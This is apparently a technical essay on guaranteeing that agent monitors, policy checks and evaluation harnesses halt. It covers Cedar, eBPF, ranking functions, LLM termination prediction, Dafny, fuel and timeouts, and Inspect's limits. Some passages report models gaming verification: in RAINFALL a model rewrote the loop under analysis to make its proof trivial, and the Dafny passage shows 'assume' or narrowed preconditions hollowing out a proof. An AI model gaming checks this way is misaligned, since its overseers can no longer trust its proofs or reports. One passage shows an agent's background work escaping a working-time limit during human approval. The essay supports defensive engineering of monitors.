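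Suppose a developer wants to let an agent send an email only if every recipient's address ends in the company's domain. Cedar can use `containsAll` to check that all the recipients are on a fixed list, but without the rejected operators it cannot apply a pattern to each member of a set whose size varies. The developer has to either maintain the list or have other code check the addresses and add the result to the request.

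The team also considered a more general version, in which the test for each member could be almost any Cedar expression. This version would have had to ban nested tests, both to keep evaluation fast and to allow analysis. With *n* tests nested on sets of two members, the evaluator may need 2^*n* steps, or about a trillion for *n* = 40.

These restrictions let a tool translate Cedar policies into logical formulas and analyze all possible requests at once. The tool can decide, for instance, whether two sets of policies always allow the same requests. This kind of equivalence is undecidable for LOOP programs. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, encoding and solving such a question took 75 milliseconds on average. In an example from AWS, the analysis detects that a refund policy can never allow a refund because it requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum.

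Developers now write AgentCore policies in Dogwood, a language compatible with Cedar. AWS says Dogwood supports two kinds of condition that Cedar cannot express. One depends on earlier events in the session, and the other on a score that a guardrail, such as a prompt-attack detector, computes during policy evaluation. Cedar's termination proof does not cover the guardrail.

### Programs inside the Linux kernel

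An agent that can run shell commands can open files, start programs and connect to servers without using a gateway, but all of these actions go through the operating system. eBPF lets administrators attach small monitoring programs to such events inside the Linux kernel. *AgentSight* (2025), by Yusheng Zheng and colleagues, presents a system that uses eBPF to observe AI agents from outside their code. Its eBPF programs, the only part of the system guaranteed to halt, record kernel events and the agent's encrypted traffic with its language model. A second language model helps interpret these records.

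eBPF programs run inside the kernel, so one that hung could freeze the machine. Before a program runs, the kernel's *verifier* therefore rejects it unless it can establish that the program accesses memory safely and halts.

The verifier simulates the program without access to its input. For each register, a slot that holds one number, it tracks which values are possible. Suppose `r1` is between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether `r1 > 10`. The verifier explores both outcomes, with `r1` between 11 and 15 on one path and between 5 and 10 on the other. The verifier skips a path only if it determines that the program will never take that path, or if it has already approved an equivalent state at the same point in the program.

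Since Linux 5.3, released in 2019, the verifier has also accepted some loops, by following them pass by pass. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, tested it on a loop that counts down from K:

```
r3 = K
r4 = 0
again:
  r4 = r4 + 1
  r3 = r3 - 1
  if r3 > 0 goto again
```

The loop plainly ends. `r3` is a ranking function for it, and a proof based on `r3` would be equally short for every K. The verifier does not look for one. It processes three instructions for each pass and 13 for the rest of the test program, or 3K + 13 in total:

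| K | Instructions the verifier processes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 313 | accepted |
| 10,000 | 30,013 | accepted |
| 50,000 | 150,013 | accepted |
| 350,000 | stops after 1,000,000 | rejected |

The verifier stops after one million instructions. This limit is fuel for the checker, which might otherwise simulate an endless loop forever, but it also means that the verifier rejects some programs that do halt. The formula implies that it would accept this program only up to K = 333,329. It would therefore reject a loop of 350,000 iterations, which a processor could run in about a millisecond.

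The loop in the test program never runs because it follows a condition that is always false, but the verifier cannot detect this. It keeps five separate descriptions of each register, four ranges and a record of the known bits, and the contradiction appears only when they are combined. For example, a range might allow the values from 5 to 11 while the known bits allow only 4 and 12, so no number satisfies both. Vishwanathan and colleagues add a check that starts at the bottom of the range and jumps to the next number that the bits allow. Here it jumps from 5 to 12, which is above 11, so the path is impossible and the verifier can skip it. With this check, the verifier processes 10 instructions whatever the value of K, though it would still reject a loop that really ran 350,000 times.

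A program can also exceed the limit without any loop. In a second test, the unreachable path contains a series of yes-or-no branches, each of which doubles the number of paths to explore. With 16 branches the verifier processes 393,224 instructions, and with 18 it exceeds the limit. A program without loops always halts, but the verifier must also check memory accesses on every path, and the same limit covers that work.

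A monitor can't observe anything if the verifier refuses to let it run, so needless rejections matter. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an outage involving Cilium, which uses eBPF to connect containers and enforce network policies. When a machine restarted, the verifier rejected valid programs because of how it handled contradictory descriptions, and an entire cluster lost its network connections.

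Programmers can run longer loops by calling helper functions in the kernel. `bpf_loop` takes a number of passes and a function to run on each one. The kernel counts the passes, much as in a LOOP program, so the verifier can check the function without following every pass. The maximum is 2^23 passes (about 8.4 million), which is more than enough for the rejected loop. Another helper runs a function on each entry of a stored table.

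These helpers weaken the verifier's guarantee about time. The function that `bpf_loop` runs can call `bpf_loop` again, and two nested loops of maximum length make 2^46 passes, about 70 trillion. At a billion passes a second, that takes nearly 20 hours. The program halts and the verifier can accept it, but it would be too slow to be useful as a monitor.

### Rules about the order of events

Some rules require the monitor to remember what has happened. One example is that an agent may not pay an invoice unless someone has approved it since its last change. A monitor for a single invoice needs just one bit of memory, which records whether a valid approval exists:

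```python
def step(approved, event):
    if event == "change":
        return False, "no violation"
    if event == "approve":
        return True, "no violation"
    if event == "pay" and not approved:
        return approved, "violation"
    return approved, "no violation"
```

The harness calls `step` on each event and passes it the bit from the previous call, starting with `False`. A short run looks like this:

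| Event | Approved before | Verdict | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| change | no | no violation | no |
| approve | no | no violation | yes |
| pay | yes | no violation | yes |
| pay | yes | no violation | yes |
| change | yes | no violation | no |
| pay | no | violation | no |

Each call makes at most three comparisons with fixed words, however long the agent has been running. This is a *finite-state monitor*, the kind of automaton Meijer describes. The second payment goes through because the rule as worded lets one approval cover any number of payments. To prevent duplicate payments, a developer must make `pay` clear the bit as well.

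*Temporal logic* is a standard notation for such rules, and a program can translate many of them into monitors automatically. The payment rule needs the operator "since", where "*p* since *q*" holds if *q* happened at some point and *p* has held at every event after it. In this rule, *p* is "this event is not a change" and *q* is "this event is an approval". "*p* since *q*" holds now if *q* holds now, or if *p* holds now and the whole statement held at the previous event. The monitor can therefore store one bit for each "since" instead of the history, and the work per event depends only on the length of the rule.

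Plain Cedar cannot store the bit, but the harness can keep it and include it in the context of each request, where a policy can read it. AgentCore's history conditions handle this kind of tracking for the developer. In an example from AWS's documentation, a condition on a transfer requires that a tool has returned the receiving account's balance within the past hour. AWS distinguishes a tool's response from the request that led to it. For the payment rule, a monitor should set the bit on the response, not the request, because the request shows only that the agent asked for approval.

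Checking the transfer condition takes more than one bit of memory, because the monitor must store the time it last received a balance for each account, and the number of accounts may have no limit. A suitable look-up table keeps the average work per event roughly constant, but its memory grows with the number of accounts. The monitor is finite-state only if the developer caps that number.

### A rule that never yields a verdict

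A monitor for the rule that every request to an agent is eventually answered needs only one bit of memory if only one request can be open at a time. A request sets the bit and an answer clears it. The monitor halts after processing each event, but it can never reach a verdict on the rule.

After any finite series of events, the rule could still hold, if the agent answers the open request and no more arrive, or fail, if another request arrives and the agent never answers it. Both futures are compatible with what the monitor has observed, so either verdict might be wrong, and the monitor must return "unknown" at every event. More computing power would not help, and neither would a device that solved the halting problem for the monitor's own code, because the events so far do not determine the answer. Specialists call such a rule *non-monitorable*.

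Other rules allow a verdict in one direction:

| Rule | Can the monitor report a violation? | Can it report that the rule will always hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No payment unless approved since the last change | yes, at the payment | no |
| The agent eventually submits a report | no | yes, at the submission |
| Every request is eventually answered | no | no |
| Every request is answered within 30 seconds | yes, at the deadline | no |

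The last rule replaces "eventually" with a deadline, which is the usual remedy. The monitor then stores the time of the open request instead of a single bit. The harness must also send the monitor regular time signals, because if the agent stops producing events, nothing else triggers the monitor to check the deadline.

An evaluation can instead require the agent to answer each request by the end of the run, and have the harness send the monitor a final event. A request still open when that event arrives violates the rule, even if a cut-off ended the run before the agent could answer.

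## Proving that an ordinary program halts

Developers usually write harnesses in ordinary languages such as Python, which allow endless loops. They can still prove that a particular loop ends, often in a few lines, and some tools find such proofs automatically. Language models can also search for proofs, but their answers need checking.

### Ranking functions and retries

A ranking function assigns a value to each state of a program, meaning each combination of values its variables can have. The assigned value must fall on every pass through the loop. The order of the possible values must also be well-founded, meaning that no sequence of them falls forever. The natural numbers qualify, because a count that starts at 50 can fall at most 50 times. The integers do not qualify because they continue below zero, and the positive fractions do not because a sequence such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 can fall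 forever.

This harness loop gives each test up to three retries if the sandbox does not respond:

```python
def run_all(tests):
    done = 0
    retries = 3
    while done < len(tests):
        result = attempt(tests[done])
        if result == "no response" and retries > 0:
            retries = retries - 1
        else:
            record(tests[done], result)
            done = done + 1
            retries = 3
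```

The pair (tests left, retries left) falls on every pass if we compare pairs *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words, by the first number and by the second only if the first numbers are equal. A retry takes (50, 3) to (50, 2), and finishing the test then takes (50, 2) to (49, 3). This order is well-founded because the number of tests left can fall only finitely often, and between two such falls the number of retries left can fall only finitely often. Neither number is a ranking function on its own, because the number of tests left stays the same after a retry and the number of retries left goes back up to 3 when a test finishes.

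Each test takes at most four attempts, so 50 tests take at most 200. The same bound follows from tracking a single total, which is four times the number of tests left plus the number of retries left for the current test. A retry lowers this total by one. Finishing a test subtracts four and resets the retries, which adds back at most three, so the total falls by at least one. The total starts at 203 and ends at 3, so the loop makes at most 200 passes.

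A lexicographic proof does not always give a bound. Suppose the sandbox service can grant each new test any natural number of retries. The pair still falls on every pass, so the loop halts if each attempt does, but nobody can state in advance how many attempts it will need. This version has no ranking function with natural numbers as values, because with two tests left, the function's value would have to exceed every number of retries that the service might grant for the last test. A developer who wants a time bound must cap the retries.

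Looking for the measure can also expose a bug. If the harness reset `retries` to 3 whenever it restarted a crashed sandbox, a crash could take the pair from (50, 2) back up to (50, 3). A test that crashed the sandbox every time would then keep the harness running forever.

Nobody has found a ranking function for the Collatz loop. The value of *n* is not one, because it rises whenever *n* is odd. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. If the loop halts from every starting value, the number of steps remaining is a ranking function, but this assumes that the number is always finite, which is what a proof would have to show.

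### Size-change termination

Recursive functions sometimes shrink their arguments in a less obvious way. This one mixes two lists of tests by taking an item from each in turn:

```python
def alternate(a, b):
    if a == []:
        return b
    return [a[0]] + alternate(b, a[1:])
```

The lists swap places at every call, so neither parameter shrinks every time. In 2001, Chin Soon Lee, Neil Jones and Amir Ben-Amram introduced *size-change termination*, a method that handles such functions without requiring the programmer to supply a measure. For each call, a tool records which new arguments are smaller than which old ones, and which are no larger. Here the new `b` is shorter than the old `a`, and the new `a` is no longer than the old `b`. Combining the records of two successive calls shows that both lists are shorter than they were two calls earlier. A finite list can't keep getting shorter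 forever, so the calls must end.

In general, the tool combines records until no new ones appear. This process always ends, because a record can only mark each pair of parameters as "smaller", "no larger" or neither, so only finitely many records are possible. The program passes if every record that stays the same when combined with itself marks some parameter as smaller than its own earlier value.

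A program can decide whether the records pass this test, though it may take a long time for functions with many parameters. A program that fails the test may still halt, because the records leave out a lot. For instance, a function that counts from `i` up to `n` fails because no parameter shrinks, unless the programmer also passes the difference `n - i`.

### Guess, check and refine

Microsoft Research's Terminator project built tools that search for a termination argument by trial and correction, and researchers applied them to Windows device drivers. The argument is a set of measures. It claims that between any two moments at the top of the loop, at least one of the measures has fallen. On `run_all`, the search could go like this:

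1. Guess that the number of retries left always falls.
2. Have a checker look for a counterexample. It finds a pass that finishes a test and puts the retries back to 3.
3. Ask whether the loop could repeat this pass forever. It could not, because each repetition uses up a test. Add "tests left" to the set.
4. Check again. Between any two moments, either the number of tests left has fallen or the number of retries has, so the loop halts.

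If the pass in step 3 could repeat forever, the tool would have found a real endless run instead.

The claim that at least one measure falls must hold between any two moments in a run, not just across single passes. For example, a loop that moves one token back and forth between two counters, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back, lowers one counter on every pass but never ends. The stricter check rejects this loop because both counters return to their starting values after two passes. When the claim does hold for every pair of moments, Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns in infinite sets, guarantees that an endless run would contain infinitely many moments with the same measure falling between any two of them. This is impossible because a natural number cannot keep falling forever. A set of measures is often easier to find than one lexicographic measure, because the tool can find each measure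 separately and never has to put them in order, but the set is harder to check.

Refinement may also go on forever, with each new measure leading to another counterexample. Because the halting problem is undecidable, a tool that never gives a wrong answer must fail to answer for some programs. It usually stops at a time limit and returns "unknown". Some of these failures have more ordinary causes. For example, many provers handle multiplication of two variables poorly and may treat the product as if it could be any number. This can't produce a false proof, but it discards facts that a proof may need, so an "unknown" is only weak evidence that a harness will hang.

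### Language models as predictors

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) compares such tools every year. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) describes an edition with 62 tools and 33,353 tasks on C programs, where termination was one of six properties. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* gave language models the 2,328 termination tasks from that edition. About two-thirds of the programs in those tasks halt on every input.

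The models could answer that a program halts, that it can run forever, or that they did not know. The witness required for an endless run was a path from the start of the program into a cycle that can repeat. For a loop that adds 2 to `x` as long as `x` is even, the path reads an even number and then goes round the loop. The researchers had UAutomizer, one of the competition's leading provers, check each witness. They used the competition's scoring, which punishes wrong answers heavily:

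| Answer | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | 2 | −32 |
| Can run forever, with a valid witness | 1 | – |
| Can run forever, without a valid witness | 0 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

At these rates, answering "halts" gains points on average only if the answer is right more than 94% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested a form of voting. They sampled ten answers per program and kept the verdict only if every answer that gave one agreed. Any disagreement became "unknown". The maximum score was 4,079:

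| Model or tool | One answer | Vote among ten |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked behind only PROTON, the winner of the category. GPT-4o gained the most from voting but still came last. Qwen3-32B gained the second most, because voting changed many of its wrong answers to "unknown", raising the share of programs with that result from 2% to 23%. The comparison between the models and the tools is rough, because the tools ran on ordinary processors with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time, while the models ran under quite different conditions.

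The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program can run forever, only 41% of its witnesses were valid, and Claude's rate was about the same. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described a path that UAutomizer did not accept. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators does, so the rate under its rules might be somewhat higher.

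A "halts" answer needed no proof. Such answers carried about 79% of the available points before the competition weighted its categories, so the scores mostly measure how often unproved predictions are right. The tools didn't have to prove their "halts" answers either. According to the paper, PROTON falls back on "high-confidence termination checks", which are not necessarily proofs. A harness that dropped its timeout whenever a model predicted "halts" would hang every time that prediction was wrong. Voting reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because ten samples from one model can share the same mistake.

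The programs that GPT-5 correctly judged to halt averaged 4,422 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while those it wrongly judged to halt averaged 13,492. Its valid witnesses came from programs averaging 4,874 tokens, and its rejected ones from programs more than twice as long. The researchers don't claim that length causes the errors, since longer programs also tend to be more complex. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on 15% of the programs in the largest multi-threaded group. A harness that runs many tests at once belongs with these harder programs.

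The researchers also tried simpler evidence, a condition on the inputs that describes exactly when the program runs forever. For the Python function `digit_sum`, the condition is `n < 0`. On 40 short programs, Claude's condition was right 87% of the time, and its witness was valid 80% of the time. On 40 others with products and squares of variables, its condition was right 77% of the time. A developer can use such a condition to reject bad inputs. However, the researchers could grade Claude's conditions only because human annotators had already worked out the correct ones.

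### Letting a checker decide

A model's mistakes do much less harm if it only proposes a ranking function and a separate program has to verify it. Giacobbe, Kroening and Parsert (2021), in *Neural Termination Analysis*, did this with very small neural networks. One of their examples is this loop:

```
while (x < y || x < z) {
  x++;
}
```

The researchers ran each program on random inputs and recorded its variables on every pass through the loop. They trained a network to output a number that falls by at least a fixed amount from each recorded pass to the next. The network's design keeps the output from going below zero. For this loop it learned max(*y* − *x*, 0) + max(*z* − *x*, 0), which falls on every pass because at least one term is still positive.

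The evidence so far covers only the recorded runs, so the researchers passed the function and the program to an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether logical formulas about numbers and other data can be true. If the solver proves that the function's output falls on every possible pass through the loop, the loop halts on every input. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". Networks with seven hidden neurons produced proofs for an average of 84 out of 110 standard benchmark programs, compared with 98 for AProVE. On 14 programs that the researchers had written to show the method's strengths, the networks produced 13 proofs and AProVE produced 3.

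The check can reject a correct function. In one of their examples, a loop increases `i` to 100 and copies it to `j` on each pass. The network may learn 100 − *j*, since `i` and `j` are always equal in the recorded runs, but the solver cannot verify this function unless it is given the fact that they are equal. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) uses a similar method with an added repair step that turns the solver's counterexamples into new training data.

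Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, replace the small network with a general language model. They illustrate their system, RAINFALL, with this loop:

```
while (x > 0) {
  x = x - y;
  y = y + 1;
}
```

If `y` starts negative, `x` rises at first. From `x` = 5 and `y` = −2, `x` goes through 7, 8, 8, 7, 5 and 2 before it reaches −2 and the loop ends. No ranking function of the form *ax* + *by* + *c* exists. A *multiphase* argument works instead. In the first phase −*y* falls until it is negative, and from then on `x` falls.

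RAINFALL prompts the model to add the ranking function to the program as code, with assertions that it decreases and is bounded below. One check then compares the result with the original program, because models sometimes change the code they are supposed to analyze. In the paper's example, the model replaced `x = x - y` with `x = x - 1`, which made the proof easy but no longer about the original program. A second check confirms that no required assertion is missing. In the third, UAutomizer tries to prove that the assertions always hold. When the model proposed *x* − 2 for the later phase, UAutomizer found that the loop still runs at `x` = 1, where the ranking function is already negative. The system gave the model this counterexample, and the model corrected the function to *x*.

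With up to six queries per program, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced verified ranking functions for 333 of 358 C programs. PROTON solved 311, and the two together solved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, GPT-5.5 solved 163, DeepSeek 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 160. These models are newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the results do not show how much prediction has improved, because every program in this test halts and has only one loop. The models may have seen these public programs in training, which could raise the success rate, but a memorized ranking function still has to pass the checks. DeepSeek failed to solve nine programs in the subset, three of them because of the checker's time limit. UAutomizer verified DeepSeek's proposals for those three when given ten minutes instead of one.

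### Writing the measure into the program

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets the programmer state the measure next to the loop. The retry loop looks like this, without the recording of results:

```
method RunAll(tests: nat) {
  var left: nat := tests;
  var retries: nat := 3;
  while left > 0
    decreases left, retries
  {
    var responded := Attempt();
    if !responded && retries > 0 {
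      retries := retries - 1;
    } else {
      left := left - 1;
      retries := 3;
    }
  }
}
```

The `decreases` line gives the lexicographic pair. To check that the pair decreases, Dafny generates formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. A programmer can then compile the verified program to Python, Java or C++, as *AxDafny* (2026) explains.

Language models can write much of the proof. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 add proofs to existing Dafny programs and checked that it didn't change the programs. It produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in the hardest of four benchmarks, 16 percentage points more than without their system. That figure counts complete proofs of correctness, and termination is only one part of each. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code writes the specification, the program and the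 proof, and the workflow includes human review.

Review matters less for halting than for correctness, because the model does not choose what "halts" means. But it can narrow the set of allowed inputs. If a model adds `requires n >= 0` to a Dafny version of `digit_sum`, the proof succeeds but does not cover −7. Dafny also has an `assume` statement, which it accepts without proof, and a `decreases *` clause, which permits a loop to run forever. A harness that accepts Dafny code from a model should check the code's input conditions against the task's and reject any code that uses `assume` or `decreases *`.

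Tools that prove termination can have bugs too. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026), a set of slides on that year's termination competition, lists a faulty termination proof by AProVE, which finished third in the termination category of SV-COMP (2026). A *termination certificate* reduces the need to trust the prover, because a simpler program can check the certificate. Lean similarly uses a small core program to recheck every proof. UAutomizer and Z3 are large programs, so using them as checkers means trusting more code.

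Certificates for "halts" answers are also becoming part of SV-COMP. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025) defines a format in which a verifier can attach ranking functions to its answer for another tool to validate. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports that the 2026 competition tried the format on 254 tasks, with three verifiers and one validator.

### What the proof takes for granted

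A termination proof applies to a program in a particular language. A C translation of `digit_sum` halts on −7, though it still returns the wrong result. It halts because C rounds integer division towards zero, so −7 / 10 gives 0. A prover that applied C's rules to the Python version would wrongly conclude that that version halts too.

Arithmetic can cause the same kind of error. Suppose that a harness doubles the delay between retries, in nanoseconds, until it reaches three seconds:

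```
uint32_t delay = 1;
while (delay < 3000000000)
  delay = delay * 2;
```

With integers of unlimited size, the loop ends after 32 passes. A 32-bit variable cannot hold 2^32, so the 32nd doubling gives 0, and so does every later one. Li and colleagues ignore overflow in their termination arguments, as earlier work does, and leave it to a separate check. Python's integers do not overflow, but it rounds floating-point numbers such as 0.1. A loop that starts at 0 and adds 0.1 until the total equals 1.0 never ends, because the total goes from 0.9999999999999999 to 1.0999999999999999.

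A proof about the source code also assumes that the compiler preserves termination. A compiler bug could introduce an endless loop that the source does not contain. Proving termination for the compiled program avoids this assumption, but the proof is usually harder to find.

For `run_all`, the most doubtful assumptions are that `attempt` does not add tests to the list and that it returns. An adaptive evaluation might add tests to follow up a surprising answer, and then the number of tests left can rise and the argument fails. In Dafny, `Attempt` would be an external method without a body, so the verifier would assume that it halts without checking. But `attempt` runs a model's code in a sandbox that may never respond, so the harness has to stop the call from outside after a set time.

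## Step budgets and timeouts

A step budget or timeout guarantees halting only if the counting can't fail and something can stop the program when it reaches the limit.

### An interpreter that always returns

Fuel turns any interpreter into a total program. Suppose that `step` carries out one step of a program, `finished` tests whether the program has ended, `answer` reads off its result, and all three always halt:

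```python
def run(state, fuel):
    if finished(state):
        return answer(state)
    if fuel == 0:
        return "out of fuel"
    return run(step(state), fuel - 1)
```

The fuel falls by one at each recursive call and cannot go below zero, so it is a ranking function for `run`, whatever program it runs. Turner's total language would accept this definition because each recursive call receives *n* when its caller received *n* + 1. In Python, a developer would write it as a loop, since Python limits recursion depth.

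In `digit_sum`, one pass through the loop counts as one step, and the state is the pair (`n`, `total`). On input 482, the state goes from (482, 0) through (48, 2) and (4, 10) to (0, 14), so the program needs three units of fuel.

| Call | 2 units | 3 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| `digit_sum(482)` | out of fuel | 14 | 14 |
| `digit_sum(-7)` | out of fuel | out of fuel | out of fuel |

With two units of fuel, both calls return "out of fuel", although the first was one step from finishing. Once a call returns an answer, more fuel can't change it, but a call that runs out might finish with more. The call with −7 never finishes, and we know this only from the earlier proof that `n` stays at −1.

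When a program runs out of fuel, the harness could restart it with twice as much fuel. If the program needs *n* steps and the first attempt gets one unit, all the attempts together take fewer than 3*n* steps. The doubling never ends on `digit_sum(-7)`, however, so the harness must also cap the number of attempts.

Fuel limits the number of steps only if every part of the program draws on the same supply. Many interpreters are recursive, and evaluate a sum by evaluating each side. Suppose that such an interpreter subtracts one unit at each function call and then passes the same remaining amount to both sides of a sum. It runs this program:

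```python
def count(n):
    if n == 0:
        return 1
    return count(n - 1) + count(n - 1)
```

The calls in `count(40)` nest 41 deep, so 50 units of fuel are enough. But there are 2^41 − 1 calls, about 2.2 trillion, which would take about 61 hours at ten million a second. The interpreter is total, but its fuel limits the depth of the calls and not their number. To limit the number, the interpreter must evaluate the left side first, then pass only the remaining fuel to the right side.

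### Steps or seconds

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable instruction format that lets a host program run untrusted code. Wasmtime, which runs Wasm code, offers a step limit and a time limit. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* demonstrates the step limit on a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The host supplies 10,000 units of fuel before each call and keeps raising the argument until a call runs out of fuel. Most instructions use one unit. A few use none, but every loop contains at least one instruction that uses fuel.

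The time limit uses an *epoch*, a number that the host increases periodically. The running code compares this number with a deadline at the start of each function and on each pass through a loop. In the documentation's example, a separate thread sleeps for one second and then raises the number, which ends a call that would have taken much longer. Epoch checks slow a program by around 10%, and fuel slows it more.

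In return, fuel gives repeatable results. A program that runs out of fuel stops at the same instruction every time, provided that nothing else about the run varies. With epochs, the same program on the same input may stop at different points on different runs, or finish. Under either limit, the host can end the program or pause it. If the host pauses a program that has run out of fuel, it can add more and let the program continue without repeating earlier steps.

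Scores should be repeatable, but a timeout can make them depend on the harness's settings. Suppose a correct solution needs two seconds of processor time and the timeout is three seconds, as in the original HumanEval. The solution passes on an idle machine. If the harness runs 16 such solutions at once on eight processor cores, each takes about four seconds and they all fail.

A program can run for a long time without using many steps. A Wasm program that calls a host function to wait for an hour executes only a few instructions, and neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt the host's code. A harness that counted lines of Python would count `sum(range(10**10))` as a single line, although it takes minutes to run.

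Proof tools can limit a computation by counting internal operations. By default, Lean allows each command 200,000 *heartbeats*, where one heartbeat is a thousand small memory allocations, so a computation that allocates nothing doesn't count toward the limit. Z3 increases a counter at many points in its code and stops when the counter reaches the resource limit. Dafny can give Z3 such a limit instead of a time limit. These counts are repeatable on one version of a tool, but an upgrade can change them, so a proof that used to fit the budget may then exceed it.

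| Limit | What it counts | Repeatable? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime fuel | Wasm instructions | yes, if the rest of the run is | time in the host's code |
| Lean heartbeats | small memory allocations | on one version | work that allocates nothing |
| Z3 resource limit | operations that Z3 chooses to count | on one version, with the same settings | work between counts |
| Processor time | time spent computing | roughly | sleeping and waiting |
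| Clock time | all elapsed time | no | nothing, but it includes delays that other programs cause |

A run limited by fuel can still differ between machines, because a Wasm program can try to grow its memory while it runs, and the attempt may succeed on one machine and fail on another. Wasmtime's *Deterministic Wasm Execution* recommends fuel over epochs for repeatable runs, and also suggests reserving the maximum memory before the program starts or rejecting programs whose memory can grow.

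A scorer can use both a step budget and a timeout. The developer sets the step budget to decide the ordinary cases, and sets the timeout well above the time the full budget normally takes to run. The timeout then fires mainly when the code is waiting for something or the sandbox is at fault, so a busy machine rarely changes a score.

### Who stops the program

Wasmtime's compiler inserts the checks for both limits, so the submitted program cannot omit them. Most harnesses have no such compiler for the code they run and must interrupt it some other way. Cancellation is *cooperative* if the running code has to take part in it, and *forced* if the operating system ends the code regardless. The methods below run from weakest to strongest:

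| Method | Does it stop `digit_sum(-7)`? | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Check inside the loop | only if that loop contains the check | the code keeps reaching the check |
| Cancellation at a yield point | no | the code regularly hands back control |
| Signal | yes, in Python's main thread | Python can run the handler, and the code does not suppress the error |
| Killing the process and its children | yes | the harness can find every child |
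| Destroying the container | yes | the container software responds |
| Separate watchdog | yes, even if the harness is stuck too | the watchdog is still running and has permission to kill |

### Inspect's limits

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation framework, can limit an agent's messages, turns, tokens and cost. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util* describes how Inspect checks these limits as "cooperative". Inspect compares token use with the limit when the agent calls the model through the framework's `generate()` function. If the agent has used 499,000 of its 500,000 tokens, the next call may exceed the limit unless the developer also caps the length of a single reply. If a shell command hangs, the agent makes no further calls, so Inspect never reaches the next check and the token limit has no effect.

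Inspect's `time_limit` measures clock time. Like many harnesses, Inspect runs multiple tasks in one thread by switching between them. A task keeps control until it reaches a *yield point*, usually an `await` in Python, where it waits and lets other tasks run. As UK AISI explains, when the time is up, Inspect cancels the block of code at its next yield point. It then raises an error where the developer opened the block, not at the call that took too long, so the error handler has to be outside the block.

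The `working_limit` is meant to be fairer to the agent because it excludes time that a sample (one task in the evaluation) spends waiting for things like a free sandbox, a person's approval, or a retry after the model's provider rejects a request because of heavy traffic. Inspect checks this limit only periodically, such as at a model call or after a stage of the task.

Measured working time can be too low. Suppose an agent starts a long calculation in the background of its sandbox and then requests approval for a tool call. If the reviewer takes two hours, the calculation keeps running, but none of those two hours count as working time. Inspect also can't detect when some remote commands are busy. The documentation therefore says to set a time limit with any working limit, and gives an example with 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of clock time.

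Even both limits together can fail. This scorer asks a model for a number and sums its digits:

```python
with time_limit(30 * 60), working_limit(10 * 60):
    reply = await ask_model()
    mark = digit_sum(int(reply))
```

The time limit works if the model never replies, because the code is waiting at an `await`. But if the model replies "-7", `digit_sum` loops forever without reaching another `await`, so Inspect can't cancel the block and the next check of the working limit never happens. Every other task and timer in that thread stops too. The backtracking pattern that takes 30 hours to reject a 40-digit answer would also block the thread.

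The remedy is to run such code in the sandbox or in a separate process and `await` the result, so that the scorer reaches a yield point immediately. Inspect's `subprocess()` function does this and accepts a timeout. It also accepts an output limit, but this only discards older text and does not stop a program that prints forever.

A slow monitor can make an agent run out of time. When a model approves an agent's tool calls, Inspect does not count the approver's tokens, cost, turns or working time towards the agent's limits, but the approver's time does count towards the time limit. If the approver needs 40 seconds per call, 20 calls use up 800 of the 900 seconds in a 15-minute limit.

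Developers can also set a limit on an agent that another agent calls as a tool. When the called agent exceeds its limit, Inspect notifies the calling model and the sample continues. The calling model can then call the agent again, and the limit applies to each call separately, so the sample also needs an overall limit.

### Signals and the Math-Verify failure

A *signal* is a notice from the operating system to a process. A Python program can call `signal.alarm(5)` to request a signal after five seconds. When the signal arrives, Python interrupts the main thread and runs a function called a handler, which can raise an error. Raising an error this way stops `digit_sum(-7)` without needing an `await`.

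There are two main exceptions. The first is a long calculation in C code, which, according to Python's *signal* documentation, may run uninterrupted for any length of time because Python calls the handler only after the calculation finishes. The documentation's example is regular expression matching on a large text, although the current standard library's matcher does check for signals as it runs. The second is that Python runs handlers only in the main thread, and trying to install one from another thread raises an error.

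The second exception caused a fault in verl, an open-source library for training language models by reinforcement learning. During training, a scorer marks the model's answers, and the marks serve as rewards. For mathematics, verl can use Math-Verify, a library that parses two answers and checks whether they are equivalent. Math-Verify used `signal.alarm()` for its timeouts, but verl's reward workers ran it outside the main thread, where the call failed.

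The failure was also silent. If the surrounding code catches such an error and leaves the score at zero, training continues with zero reward for a correct answer.

The first fix turned off Math-Verify's timeouts, which let scoring work but left the workers unprotected from answers that Math-Verify could not parse in reasonable time. MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, a change proposed in 2026, reports that reward workers could hang indefinitely on complex or adversarial answers. The change moves Math-Verify into a pool of four separate processes, each with its own main thread, so the alarm works again. As a fallback, the worker waits at most 30 seconds for a result. The release notes for verl 0.8.0 list both changes.

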